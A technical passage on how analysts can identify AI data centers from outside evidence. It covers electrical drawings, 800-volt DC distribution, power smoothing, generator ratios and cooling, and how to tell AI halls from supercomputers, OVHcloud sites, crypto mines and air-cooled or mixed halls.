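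The floor-area method for estimating rack power also works for a whole building if the analyst can judge how much of the floor the halls take up. At 2.75 square metres per rack, Port Washington's racks would average 12 kW if the halls filled the building and 24 kW if they filled half of it. Modern cloud data centers typically have racks of 15 to 20 kW, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. With the same area per rack and halls filling half the building, those data centers would have 2.7 to 3.6 kW per square metre of building floor.

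A density above about 4 kW per square metre is a good reason to suspect AI, provided that the analyst has allowed for multiple storeys and spare cooling units. Between 2 and 4 kW per square metre, the building could easily be either an AI or a conventional data center. A lower density is only weak evidence against AI, especially if the site is unfinished or the floor area is uncertain. A floor plan would improve the estimate more than a sharper image of the fans, because the result depends heavily on the data hall's share of the floor area.

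## Checking the electrical design

Electrical drawings often show how much power each row or rack can receive, so they can settle questions that cooling equipment and floor area leave open. Equipment near the grid connection, like cooling towers, mainly indicates the site's total power. The panels and cables near the racks are better evidence of AI because their ratings depend on how much power the owner concentrates in each row or rack.

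### From the substation to the rack

A large data center takes power from the grid through a substation, which lowers the voltage to a medium level such as 13.8 or 34.5 kilovolts (kV). Transformers closer to the halls lower it again, to 415 or 480 volts (V). Switchboards divide the power between parts of the building, and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) provides battery power during outages. Panels or overhead busways then bring the power to the racks. A busway is a long enclosure with metal bars inside, which the racks below tap into.

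All of this equipment normally carries alternating current (AC), which changes direction many times a second. Chips need direct current (DC), which flows one way, so power supplies in each rack convert AC to DC. The power supplies in Nvidia's present design produce 54 V, according to the company's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*.

A conventional hall and an AI hall can have the same equipment almost all the way to the rack. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Meta put them in one of its traditional data centers, which has five buildings with four halls each. Each hall has three main switchboards, typically rated at about 3 MW. Meta planned for 2.7 MW of IT power from each switchboard, up from 2.5 MW in earlier deployments,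 so an analyst who saw only the switchboards would have no reason to suspect AI.

Each switchboard feeds smaller panels that can each supply up to 197.5 kW. One panel could support 19 ordinary racks at 10 kW each, but only four 36-GPU racks, for which Meta budgets 49 kW each.

The drawings for the same site can be misread in two ways. Meta installs more panel capacity than the switchboards can supply, so adding up the panels overstates the hall's power. Meta also budgets 49 kW for the rack because it limits each GPU to less than its maximum power and assumes that the rack's components won't all peak together. Ardestani and colleagues put the rack's maximum at 72 kW without those allowances. The budget falls just below the 50 kW threshold for rack schedules, even though the rack is full of accelerators.

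### Reading the rack feeds

Large data centers distribute AC in three phases, which means that three conductors carry currents that peak in turn. The current in each conductor is:

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage × power factor)

The power factor, the fraction of voltage times current that does useful work, is close to 1 for modern server power supplies. At 415 V and a power factor of 1, a 10 kW rack draws 14 amps (A) and a 130 kW rack draws about 180 A.

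One small cable can carry 14 A, and an ordinary rack usually has a second cable as a backup. A dense rack needs a thick bundle of cables. *800 VDC Architecture*, an Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes eight 60-amp cables for racks of up to 145 kW, six of which can carry the load. Vera Rubin racks use 100-amp cables, of which three out of four are enough. Eight 60-amp cables to a single rack position would be hard to explain in a conventional hall.

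If the drawings show only a busway, its rating sets an upper limit on the racks below it:

highest average rack power = √3 × voltage × busway rating ÷ number of racks

ASHRAE reports that very large data centers use busways of 800 A, 1,200 A or more. At 415 V, a 1,200 A busway can carry 863 kW, which allows about 22 kW per rack for 40 racks, or 108 kW per rack for eight. Usable power is lower because engineers leave a margin, commonly 20% in the United States. A second busway along the same row may be a spare rather than extra capacity.

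### Why designs are moving to 800 volts

In a direct-current system, the current equals the power divided by the voltage. A 600 kW rack would draw 11,100 A at 54 V but 750 A at 800 V. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the same metal bar would lose about 220 times as much power at 54 V.

Designers can reduce those losses with more copper, but copper takes up space and adds weight. Nvidia estimates that a 1 MW rack running on 54 V would need up to 200 kg of copper bars. The rack's power supplies could take up 64 units of height, more than a standard rack has.

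Switching from the 415 V AC that reaches the rack today to 800 V DC would reduce a 600 kW rack's current from 835 A in each of three conductors to 750 A in each of two. The larger gains come from moving the bulky power supplies out of the rack and converting the power fewer times. Nvidia says today's chain of conversions can lose more than 10% of the power.

An ordinary 10 kW rack has little need for 800-volt distribution, because it draws only 185 A even at 54 V. That makes 800-volt distribution a more specific sign of AI than most of the cooling equipment, which conventional halls also use.

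The simplest way to introduce 800 V is with a power rack, a cabinet beside the accelerator racks that takes in AC and sends out 800 V DC. Nvidia's first version has twelve 100-amp AC cables. According to Huntington and Tu, a power rack can supply about 660 kW and serve two accelerator racks. Each DC cable carries 125 A, or 100 kW, so a 227 kW Rubin rack needs at least three. A converter inside the accelerator rack lowers the voltage to 54 V, so existing rack designs can use the new supply.

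Power racks, like liquid-to-air sidecars, lower the average density on a floor plan. Two 227 kW racks and the power rack they share average 151 kW per position. Suppliers sometimes call power racks sidecars too, but these connect to neighbouring racks through heavy electrical cables rather than coolant hoses.

Some drawings may show "±400 V" instead. One conductor is then 400 V above ground and the other is 400 V below, so the difference between them is still 800 V. TechRadar's *Microsoft, Google, and Meta have borrowed EV tech* describes a joint design called Mt. Diablo that uses this voltage and puts the conversion equipment in separate cabinets. ASHRAE thinks ±400 V could be an interim step, because it fits existing standards and uses more common components.

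### What was running by late 2026

Most of the 800 V equipment was still on order or in development. Huntington and Tu describe 480 V AC as the default for current AI sites and present 800 V as an additional option, not a replacement.

| Equipment | Power | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC feeds to each rack | Up to 330 kW per rack | Standard | Huntington and Tu |
| Power rack | About 660 kW | Production planned from the third quarter of 2026 | Huntington and Tu |
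| Converter at the end of a row | Up to 2 MW | Expected from the third quarter of 2027 | Huntington and Tu |
| Outdoor converter for a hall | About 4.8 MW | In development for new sites | Huntington and Tu |
| Next generation, converting 34.5 kV directly | About 10 MW | Expected toward 2029 | Huntington and Tu |

The last two would be the easiest to spot from outside, because Nvidia wants suppliers to deliver the hall-sized converters in outdoor containers. The newest designs use solid-state transformers, which change voltage with fast electronic switches and need less space than conventional transformers. Most solid-state transformers on sale accept about 15 kV, but many large AI sites distribute power at 34.5 kV.

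Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, published in August 2026, still described the power rack as arriving in the second half of the year. Racks that use 800 V internally will take longer. *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp* (Chen, 2026) reports a SemiAnalysis forecast that their large-scale deployment could slip from 2027 to beyond 2028.

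The best candidate for a working 800-volt AI site is the Chinese company Envision's campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. EconoTimes' *Envision Activates 800 V DC System for AI Workloads in China* (2026) reports Envision's claim that the system is carrying AI workloads. The system takes in 10 kV AC and combines solid-state transformers with batteries. The first phase is 120 MW, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026). Envision hasn't disclosed how much of that is in use, and a contractor said in late October that construction and commissioning were unfinished.

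Other projects are much smaller. JTC's *ST Telemedia Global Data Centres launches Southeast Asia’s first HVDC-powered AI infrastructure* describes a testbed in Singapore for loads of at least 325 kW, which is less than two Rubin racks at full power.

An AI hall that opened in 2026 will usually have AC feeds, so the lack of 800-volt equipment is not evidence against AI use. A plan that includes this equipment is strong evidence that the owner expects very dense racks, even if the racks haven't arrived.

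### Smoothing the power swings of training

Training a large model often requires thousands of GPUs to work in step. They alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and their power draw falls during each exchange and then jumps back. Nvidia says a rack can swing between about 30% and 100% of its power within milliseconds. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a rack with built-in energy storage, reports an 80% drop in power for an H100.

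Servers in a conventional hall run unrelated jobs, so most of the fluctuations in their power draw cancel out. Suppose that each of 2,400 racks typically varies by 3 kW around an average of 10 kW. If the racks vary independently, the total varies by 3 × √2,400 = 147 kW, or 0.6% of the hall's 24 MW. If they all rise and fall together, it varies by 7.2 MW, or 30%. Swings of that size can wear out equipment and disturb the grid.

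Capacitors, which store small amounts of energy and release it quickly, can fill the shortest gaps. Each 18.3 kW power supply in Nvidia's power rack stores 1,200 joules for this purpose, enough to cover a 70% swing for about a tenth of a second or to run at full output for 66 milliseconds. An ordinary server power supply typically stores enough for 10 to 20 milliseconds. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that supercapacitors, a larger type, tolerate very frequent charging but can't supply power for minutes.

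Batteries handle slower changes, such as the start or end of a training job. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grid operator in Alberta, Canada, limits large loads to changes of 10 MW a minute. If a job's power suddenly fell from 100 MW to 30 MW, the site would have to spread the reduction in its grid demand over seven minutes. During that time it would draw about 4 MWh more than it needed, and a battery large enough to store that electricity could fill one or more outdoor containers.

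Outdoor batteries show up in satellite images, but they are weak evidence of AI because owners also install them to store renewable power, reduce peak charges or replace generators. Extra capacitors are more specific to AI, because a conventional hall has little use for them. But they sit inside the power equipment, so an analyst would need a parts list or an inspection to find them.

Some AI sites have neither. Meta smooths the power swings at its 150 MW site with software that gives the GPUs meaningless calculations whenever their real work pauses. Ardestani and colleagues found that this completely removed the power pulses from training and slowed the work by less than 3%. Halls that mainly run finished models may not need smoothing, since ASHRAE says their power use tends to be steadier.

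For the same reason, a steady reading on a site's electricity meter doesn't rule out training. Fluctuations can also have causes other than training. Song and colleagues list an 11-hertz oscillation at Meta data centers in 2017, caused by an interaction between the server power supplies and the building's wiring.

### Comparing backup generators with the load

Air permits are the best public source on backup power, because diesel generators emit pollution when they run. The permits typically list the number of generators and the rating of each. An analyst can compare them with the site's power:

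generator ratio = generator capacity without spares ÷ total facility power

Suppose a permit lists 44 generators of 3 MW each, including four spares. Without the spares, their capacity is 120 MW. If the facility also draws 120 MW at its peak, the ratio of backup capacity to peak power is 1, which is the usual design. If it draws 400 MW, the ratio is 0.3. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity well below peak power is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers.

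Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that the local grid at the company's Fairwater site in Atlanta is reliable enough to do without on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power feeds for the GPUs. It gives the expected availability as 99.99%, which would mean about 53 minutes without power in an average year. Microsoft says the decision lowered costs and shortened construction.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the site's IT power at 321 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the whole facility would draw 385 MW, and backing up all of it would take about 130 generators of 3 MW each. Leaving out most of the generators saves money, land and a lot of permitting.

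The damage from an outage also depends on what the computers are doing. If a training run stops, the operator can restart it from the last saved copy of the model and may lose an hour or so of computing, whereas a bank's customers notice a failure at once. Similarly, a crypto mine loses only the income it would have earned during the outage, so crypto mines often have little backup power.

An AI site will probably still protect some of its equipment, including data storage, networks and coolant pumps. In Meta's power budget, the network and supporting servers account for roughly a sixth of the 150 MW. A site that protected little else could have a ratio of 0.2 or 0.3. Batteries don't necessarily mean full backup. w.media's *Microsoft launches “planet-scale AI superfactory” in Atlanta* reports that the Atlanta site uses on-site energy storage to steady its demand on the grid.

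Several mistakes can produce a misleadingly low ratio. A permit may cover only the first phase of construction, while the power figure is for the finished campus. If the power figure comes from counting cooling units, overestimating it by a factor of 1.4 could make a fully backed-up site appear to have a ratio of 0.7. A cutoff of about 0.5 is therefore more sensible than a cutoff of 1.

Gas turbines, which some sites use as their main power source, can raise the ratio. They need air permits, as emergency generators do, but the permitted running hours usually distinguish the two because operators run emergency generators mostly for tests and power cuts. Local rules can also affect the ratio. Song and colleagues report that since December 2025 Ireland's grid operator has required data centers of about 10 MW or more to provide generation on site or nearby, regardless of what they compute.

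### How specific the electrical features are

| Feature | Strength as evidence of AI | Where to find it | Use in conventional halls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large substation and transformers | None | Images, plans, permits | Already common |
| Panels or busways that allow over 50 kW per rack | Strong, except for supercomputers | Electrical plans | Likely to spread slowly |
| Six or more 60-amp feeds to one rack | Strong, except for supercomputers | Rack schedules, inspections | Unlikely soon |
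| 800 V or ±400 V DC | Very strong | Electrical plans, purchase records | Unlikely before 2030 |
| Extra capacitors for power swings | Strong | Parts lists, inspections | Little reason to adopt |
| Large outdoor batteries | Weak | Images, permits | Already in use |
| Generators for less than half the load | Moderate | Air permits, images | Possible where work can move between sites |

The forecast for 800 V is the least certain. ABB, which makes electrical equipment for both kinds of data center, says AC remains ideal for those built around ordinary processors. Huawei expects AC and DC to coexist for a long time. But more than 80 companies are building hardware to the 800-volt specification, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture from Concept to Production*, and competition between them could bring prices down. An owner with a DC supply for accelerators might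 then connect ordinary racks to it to avoid maintaining two systems. An analyst could then no longer tell from the voltage which racks in that building held accelerators, and would have to rely on the rating of each rack's feed.

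## Dense halls without AI and AI halls without liquid cooling

Very dense racks need liquid cooling and heavy power feeds whatever their chips compute, so these three markers are not independent evidence of AI. An analyst who finds all three still has to rule out other kinds of dense hall. Scientific supercomputers are the hardest to tell apart from AI halls, while some cloud hosts and crypto mines share only some of the markers. An analyst can also miss an AI hall whose accelerators are in ordinary air-cooled racks.

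### Supercomputers without accelerators

ARCHER2, until recently the UK's national supercomputer, would have passed most tests for an AI hall. *ARCHER2*, a page from EPCC, the Edinburgh computing center that hosted the machine, lists 23 water-cooled HPE Cray EX cabinets. They held 5,860 servers, each with two ordinary AMD processors, and the only GPUs were 16 in an attached test system. Jackson, Simpson and Turner (2023), in *Emissions and energy efficiency on large-scale high performance computing facilities*, measured an average draw of 3,220 kW over five months, or 140 kW per cabinet, which is more than a GB200 rack draws. The operators later changed the processors' settings to save electricity, which lowered the average to 110 kW per cabinet.

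Lockwood's *Cray EX* gives the cabinet's width as 1.18 metres, about twice that of a standard rack. Even if each cabinet counted as two rack positions, ARCHER2 would have had 70 kW per position, well above the 50 kW threshold.

ARCHER2's cooling also resembled a new AI hall's. According to HPE, the cabinets have no fans and release no hot air into the room, so nearly all their heat leaves in liquid, as in a Rubin rack. One of HPE's large CDUs can remove 1.6 MW and serves up to four cabinets. At that rating, ARCHER2's six CDUs could have removed 9.6 MW, three times what the cabinets drew. An analyst who relied on the CDU count would have mistaken ARCHER2 for an AI hall and overestimated its power.

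ARCHER2's users were due to lose access on November 20, 2026, according to ARCHER2 (2026), but the UK's weather service has a larger machine of the same kind in daily use. The Met Office's *A year of cloud-powered weather forecasting* describes a system with about 1.8 million cores, all in ordinary processors. At ARCHER2's power per core it would draw 7.7 MW, though newer processors probably need less. Microsoft supplies it as a service on HPE Cray EX machines. According to Selwood (2025), it consists of four systems in two centers, outside the Met Office's own data center. Computer Weekly reports that AI is still peripheral to the Met Office's scientific modelling, although anyone who found dense, liquid-cooled cabinets in a hall that Microsoft runs would reasonably suspect AI.

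### Telling processors from GPUs in the same cabinet

The Cray EX cabinet can also hold GPUs, which make it draw much more power. Frontier, a US machine with four AMD GPUs in each server, has about 74 cabinets, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*. Its entry in TOP500's ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, *Frontier*, lists its power as 24.6 MW. El Capitan, another US machine, has 87 cabinets and draws 30 MW while running the ranking's benchmark, according to Lockwood's *El Capitan*.

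| Supercomputer | Main chips | Cabinets | Power | Power per cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER2, with its original settings | Ordinary processors | 23 | 3.2 MW | 140 kW |
| ARCHER2, with power-saving settings | Ordinary processors | 23 | 2.5 MW | 110 kW |
| Frontier | GPUs | 74 | 24.6 MW | 333 kW |
| El Capitan | Accelerators that combine a GPU and a processor | 87 | 30 MW | 345 kW |

A cutoff of 200 kW per cabinet would classify these machines correctly but misclassify newer ones. HPE now offers blades (thin server units that slide into the cabinet) with eight 500-watt processors each. A cabinet holds 64 blades, so the processors alone could draw 256 kW.

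The number of network switches is no better as a sign of an AI data center. HPE describes 16 as typical for a cabinet of ordinary processors and 32 for a cabinet of accelerators. ARCHER2 used ordinary processors but had 768 switches, or 33 per cabinet, so it would have looked like a GPU machine by this measure.

Purchase records are more reliable because the blades have different model numbers. HPE's EX4252 holds only ordinary processors, while the EX254n holds Nvidia GPUs. An inspector can recognize the cabinet by the red and blue water hoses at the front, whereas Nvidia's liquid-cooled racks have their manifolds at the back. The inspector still has to read the model numbers or open a blade to find out which chips are inside. Analysts without access can often look the machine up, since research centers tend to publish details of their hardware.

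A site's size and age also help distinguish AI data centers from scientific supercomputers. El Capitan, which led the TOP500 ranking in November 2024, has a peak power of 34.8 MW, so a liquid-cooled site of several hundred megawatts is very unlikely to be a scientific supercomputer. Before Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, direct-to-chip cooling was largely confined to government supercomputers and Google's own AI hardware, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. A 3 MW liquid-cooled hall that opened at a university in 2019 therefore probably houses a supercomputer.

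Many supercomputers now also run AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory designed Frontier for simulation and AI, and Frontier's GPUs make it AI-dedicated by the definition used here. The laboratory has since ordered two more machines, Discovery and Lux. insideHPC's *HPE to Build AMD-Powered Exascale and AI Supercomputers for Oak Ridge* (2025) describes Discovery as a machine for both science and AI, and Lux as a dedicated AI cluster with liquid-cooled AMD GPUs.

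Discovery will use Cray GX, the successor to Cray EX. Lockwood reports that the new cabinet accepts water at 40 °C and can hold different types of blade, so an analyst may have to estimate the accelerators' share of power within a single cabinet.

### Cloud hosts that water-cool ordinary servers

The French cloud company OVHcloud has cooled its servers with water since 2003. It reports 34 data centers with more than 450,000 servers. Water flows through metal blocks on the processors and carries the heat to dry coolers outdoors. OVHcloud uses this system in all its servers, so an analyst could find CDUs, pipes to every rack and a row of dry coolers at a data center that hosts ordinary websites.

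These halls differ from AI halls in their rack density. OVHcloud says it is installing its newest racks at Roubaix in a room with nearly 60 racks and 2,000 servers, or about 33 servers per rack. If each server drew 500 watts, a rack would draw 17 kW and the room about 1 MW. For a rack to reach 50 kW, each server would have to draw 1.5 kW.

If there is no rack schedule, the number of servers per rack is the next best evidence. The cooling equipment can't show whether an OVHcloud hall is used for AI, because the company also puts its water blocks on GPUs. OVHcloud's *Industrial excellence meets artificial intelligence* describes a new dry cooler with half as many fans as the previous model, so a formula that estimates capacity from fan count, based on other products, might underestimate how much heat it can remove.

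OVHcloud is unusual among cloud companies, but a worldwide search that relied on liquid cooling alone could produce as many as 34 false positives from its sites. For comparison, Epoch AI's database contains 96 AI data centers. Checking who operates each building would flag nearly all of the OVHcloud sites for a closer look.

### Enterprise racks and mainframes

Dense racks of business servers can resemble racks of air-cooled accelerators. Read and Schulz, writing for the data center company Equinix, recommend rear-door heat exchangers or coolers between racks for cabinets of 25 to 45 kVA (roughly 25 to 45 kW). A full rack of H100 servers, at 41 kW, falls in that range and may have the same cooling.

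Server height usually distinguishes an air-cooled AI rack from a dense rack without AI. An H100 server is typically 8 rack units tall, or about 36 cm, because its chips need very large heat sinks, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. An ordinary server is 1 or 2 units tall. A 40 kW rack with four tall servers therefore probably holds accelerators, while one with 20 or more thin servers probably doesn't. A photograph or drawing of the rack's front is enough to check this. Server height doesn't help with direct-to-chip cooling, because cold plates are short enough for liquid-cooled accelerators to fit in thin trays.

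Mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments use to process transactions, are less likely to be confused with AI equipment. Some models have had water cooling, so a pipe to one or two cabinets in a bank's data center is weak evidence of AI. But a mainframe usually takes up only a few cabinets, so it wouldn't explain a hall with hundreds of liquid-cooled racks. Mainframes can also sit beside more modern equipment. Selwood notes that the Met Office still uses them.

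### Crypto mines

Cryptocurrency mines are the false positives most similar to AI data centers in total power. The US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 mines and found the maximum power of 101 of them. Their combined maximum power was 10,275 MW, an average of 102 MW each. The operators of two mines at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, estimated that each mine could need up to 500 MW.

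An analyst who mistook all 101 mines for AI data centers would count about 10 million H100-equivalents that don't exist, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents. They use the mines as an example of why a large, steady load isn't enough to identify an AI data center.

Cryptocurrency mines can also be dense. A common mining machine draws about 3.5 kW, so a shelf unit with 20 of them would draw 70 kW. Most mines cool their machines with outside air and large fans, but some immerse them in liquid. Riot Platforms installed immersion tanks in part of its Rockdale mine. A tank can hold more than 150 kW of equipment, and outdoor coolers still have to remove the heat. A plan showing only an immersion hall's power and cooling would look much like a plan for a hall of AI accelerators.

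The network is a better way to tell a mine from an AI hall. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) explains that mining machines look for a number that solves a puzzle. Each machine can try numbers on its own, so it needs only a slow connection. Accelerators that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so their halls need fast switches and thick bundles of cable between the servers. A 100 MW hall with almost no network equipment is very probably a mine.

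Electricity records can also help distinguish mines from AI halls. According to EIA, miners often cut their power use when prices rise or when the grid operator asks. A Texas program for large flexible users enlisted up to 1,530 MW, with miners among its main participants. A site that repeatedly shuts down almost completely on hot afternoons is more likely to be a mine, because idle accelerators cost their owners far more than idle mining machines. Many mines also keep their machines in stacked shipping containers, though AI halls can be modular too.

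A site built as a cryptocurrency mine may now be used for AI. Core Scientific, a US mining company, began converting several of its mines in 2024 to house Nvidia GPUs for the cloud company CoreWeave. Developers value such sites for their existing grid connections, because new ones can take years to obtain. Mining chips can't run AI because they are built for a single task, so a conversion replaces the hardware and usually much of the cooling.

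EIA's list dates from January 2024, and the agency has since dropped the survey that would have updated it. The Congressional Research Service still used the same figures in April 2026 and warned that the map of mines was incomplete. Before dismissing a site because it is on the list, an analyst should look for newer permits and images. New chillers, CDUs, backup generators or enclosed halls would suggest a conversion.

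### The same accelerators in more racks

Air-cooled accelerator servers are the most common source of false negatives, because an owner can choose how many to put in a rack. Nvidia's H100 server has eight GPUs and draws about 10 kW. An owner with 10 MW of these servers has 1,000 of them, or 8,000 GPUs, and could install one, two or four per rack. At 2.75 square metres per rack, the hall would need the following space:

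| Rack power | Servers per rack | Racks | Floor area | Power per square metre | Air per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 1 | 1,000 | 2,750 m² | 3.6 kW | 0.7 m³/s |
| 20 kW | 2 | 500 | 1,375 m² | 7.3 kW | 1.4 m³/s |
| 40 kW | 4 | 250 | 690 m² | 14.5 kW | 2.8 m³/s |

The figures leave out network and storage racks and assume that the air warms by 12 K. At 10 kW per rack, the hall has the same density as an ordinary data center, and at 20 kW it resembles a modern cloud hall. Neither would reach the 30 kW threshold for a hall's average density. The 40 kW version would exceed it but would not reach the 50 kW threshold for individual racks.

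Owners have ordinary reasons to spread servers out. An older hall may not be able to supply enough air for four servers per rack, and packing them together saves little above 20 to 25 kW per rack. An owner could also spread them out to hide the hall's purpose, at modest cost. Epoch AI assumes $26 billion of computing equipment and $12 billion of construction for each gigawatt of IT power, or $260 million and $120 million for a 10 MW hall. Going from four servers per rack to one would add 750 racks and about 2,060 square metres of floor, but the hall would need the same GPUs, and its total power and heat would hardly change.

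Spreading the servers out does not hide the building. If the hall with one server per rack were in a building twice the hall's size, at 5,500 square metres, an array of cooling towers would still look unusual beside such a small building. The towers wouldn't show whether the building held accelerators or ordinary servers.

The racks would look odd because each would hold only one H100 server, which takes up 8 of the roughly 42 units and leaves about four-fifths of the rack empty. An inspector who saw a thousand racks this empty should ask which servers they hold, even if the rack schedule lists an ordinary 10 kW per rack.

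Owners can also spread newer chips across more racks. An air-cooled B300 server draws about 14 kW, so an owner could put one in each rack and stay at about 14 kW per rack. Owners can't do this with the GPUs of a 72-GPU rack because those GPUs have to sit close together.

An analyst can't always tell from a server's model how it is cooled. For example, HPE sells direct liquid cooling as an option for its XD670 GPU server. Some halls also combine methods. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report both rear-door heat exchangers and direct-to-chip cooling at xAI's first Memphis site. If an order names the accelerator, the analyst should give that more weight than a lack of liquid-cooling equipment.

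### Amazon's buildings without visible fans

Amazon's standard data center, an example given by Epoch AI, is harder to identify from images because it holds tens of thousands of Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues observed something similar at an Amazon campus in Manassas, Virginia, where the largest building has 50 MW of IT power but no apparent chillers, dry coolers or cooling towers.

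Amazon is believed to cool its halls with outside air, which would enter through louvers (slatted openings in the walls) and leave through exhaust fans on the roof. Microsoft and Meta have used similar designs for ordinary servers, with water evaporating into the incoming air on hot days. The lack of large cooling units is therefore not evidence for or against AI. An analyst should record the building's cooling capacity as unknown, because entering zero would remove the building from the estimate.

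The 50 MW Manassas building could hide about 57,000 chips if each chip draws 500 watts and the rest of the IT equipment raises the total by a factor of 1.74. That fits Epoch AI's description, but the building could equally hold ordinary cloud servers.

Ground-level photographs of the louvers could help an analyst estimate the total power of an air-cooled building. Removing 50 MW of heat with air that warms by 12 K takes about 3,500 cubic metres of air a second. At 2 metres a second, that air would need some 1,700 square metres of louvers, which would cover long stretches of wall. The estimate is rough because wall openings vary in design and the air may move faster. Substations and generator permits provide further checks.

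Recognizing a company's architecture can help an analyst find these buildings. When Epoch AI read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched satellite images for cleared land and compared the new buildings with an Amazon site it had already identified in Indiana. The match showed that the buildings were Amazon's. An analyst needs other evidence, such as a company statement or records of chip deliveries, to work out what is inside them.

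Newer chips may reduce this problem. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less viable as power densities rise, and Amazon offered both air-cooled and liquid-cooled racks when it launched Trainium3 in December 2025. Liquid-cooled racks don't always need visible outdoor units, since a sidecar can release their heat into the hall's air. Still, new dry coolers or chillers beside a standard Amazon building would be a good reason to investigate.

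### Inference chips and older accelerators

Some accelerators draw so little power that they barely change a rack's density. Nvidia's L4, a card for running finished models (inference) and processing video, draws at most 72 watts. Eight L4s in a server would draw at most 576 watts, not much more than one of the most powerful processors in ordinary servers today. If the rest of the server drew 700 watts, a rack with 12 of these servers would hold 96 accelerators and draw about 15 kW. A hall full of such racks would be dedicated to AI, but no one could tell from its density or cooling.

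Inference as a whole probably won't move to racks like these. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reject the common view that inference will require low-power servers and air cooling. They expected the GB200 rack to be the cheapest way to run large language models as well as to train them. Low-power cards suit smaller models and lighter workloads, so an analyst can mostly ignore them when looking for the largest training sites, but needs to include them in a complete count of accelerators.

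Older accelerators cause similar errors. Nvidia's A100 server, released in 2020, has eight GPUs and draws at most 6.5 kW. A rack with four of these servers draws at most 26 kW, below every threshold suggested for AI. A 10 MW hall could hold about 12,300 A100s. Each has roughly a third of an H100's peak 8-bit performance, so a capacity estimate that missed the hall would be about 3,900 H100-equivalents too low, compared with 8,000 if the same power went to H100 servers.

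Few lists of AI data centers would correct that mistake. Epoch AI limits its database, with some exceptions, to sites that began operating in 2024 or later. Older halls make up a smaller share of total capacity each year, but an inspectorate accounting for every accelerator would need sales records or declarations to find these halls.

### How the two kinds of hall are changing

Rising chip power is making new air-cooled AI halls rarer. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks all need direct-to-chip cooling. Chips that draw 1,500 watts or more need very large heat sinks and strong fans if they are cooled by air, which makes it hard to place many of them close together. False negatives should therefore fall as owners replace air-cooled H100 and B300 servers. The decline could be slow, because an owner can keep old servers running for years or move them to a cheaper building.

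Ordinary servers are also using more powerful processors. Uptime Institute reports that 350- to 500-watt processors are increasingly common and expects 600-watt ones soon. According to the same analysis, the industry generally considers liquid cooling justified from 20 to 30 kW per rack. Supporting liquid cooling adds about 5% to 10% to the construction cost of a new data center, but it could eventually lower costs if manufacturers standardized on liquid-cooled servers. More owners might then use liquid cooling for ordinary servers, as OVHcloud has for two decades, and treating it as a sign of AI would produce more false positives.

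Uptime Institute doesn't think that outcome is inevitable. It writes that "air cooling will cope" with the coming servers, although fans will use more power. It recommends servers 2 rack units tall instead of 1, since they have room for larger fans, which can move the same amount of air more efficiently. In its example, a 1-unit server at low load used about 30% more power than a 2-unit server doing the same work.

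That choice would affect the density threshold. A rack holds about 20 two-unit servers, which would draw 40 kW at 2 kW each, or about 40 one-unit servers, which would draw 80 kW. If owners follow Uptime Institute's advice, conventional racks will stay below 50 kW. If they instead fill racks with thin, liquid-cooled servers, some racks will exceed the 50 kW threshold, and an analyst would need to raise it to around 100 kW or find out what the servers contain.

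Rack density should remain a useful sign of an AI data center for longer than liquid cooling. The power draw of Nvidia's racks is rising much faster than that of the typical rack in Uptime Institute's survey, so ordinary halls can adopt liquid cooling without coming close to the density of AI halls.

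## Judging mixed, convertible and modular sites

Rack power density and liquid cooling are easiest to interpret in a hall with one kind of rack, but many AI sites have several. *Building to Suit in an AI World* (2025), by EdgeConneX, a company that builds and runs data centers, reports that most data centers supporting AI also run traditional workloads. An analyst may find a campus with separate AI and conventional buildings, a hall with both kinds of rack, a hall that could hold either, or a set of prefabricated modules.

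### Four kinds of mixed site

A campus can hold both AI and conventional buildings. Meta (2025) describes its usual campus as five or more identical buildings, and its Prometheus cluster in Ohio occupies several such buildings, along with tents and rented space nearby. The analyst should classify each building separately, because treating the whole campus as AI could mean counting thousands of ordinary servers as accelerators.

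A single building can also contain both AI and non-AI halls. A Huawei reference design for a 15.2 MW building has four AI halls and two halls for what Huawei calls common racks. Each AI hall has 64 liquid-cooled racks at 50 kW and 24 network racks at 12 kW, while each common hall has 60 air-cooled racks at 10 kW. Racks average 40 kW in the AI halls, 10 kW in the common halls and 32 kW across the building.

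Some operators put low- and high-density racks in one hall. EdgeConneX offers anything from 10 kW to over 500 kW per rack and says it can balance different loads within the same hall. A 12 MW hall could hold 1,200 racks at 10 kW each, or 24 at 500 kW. The advertised range shows only what is possible, so an analyst needs the rack schedule to find out what the customer chose.

A convertible hall lets its owner decide later how much air and liquid cooling to use. The *AIDC Facility Reference Design White Paper* (2025), by the equipment maker Huawei and the engineering firm Meinhardt, recommends one outdoor cooling plant that can serve air-cooled and liquid-cooled equipment in different proportions. The main coolant pipes are large enough for the densest rack the owner expects, and narrower branches can serve racks that draw less power. The paper also recommends ceilings about 7 metres high and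 floors that can carry 2,000 kg per square metre. These features suggest that an owner wants room for dense racks, but the hall can operate without any.

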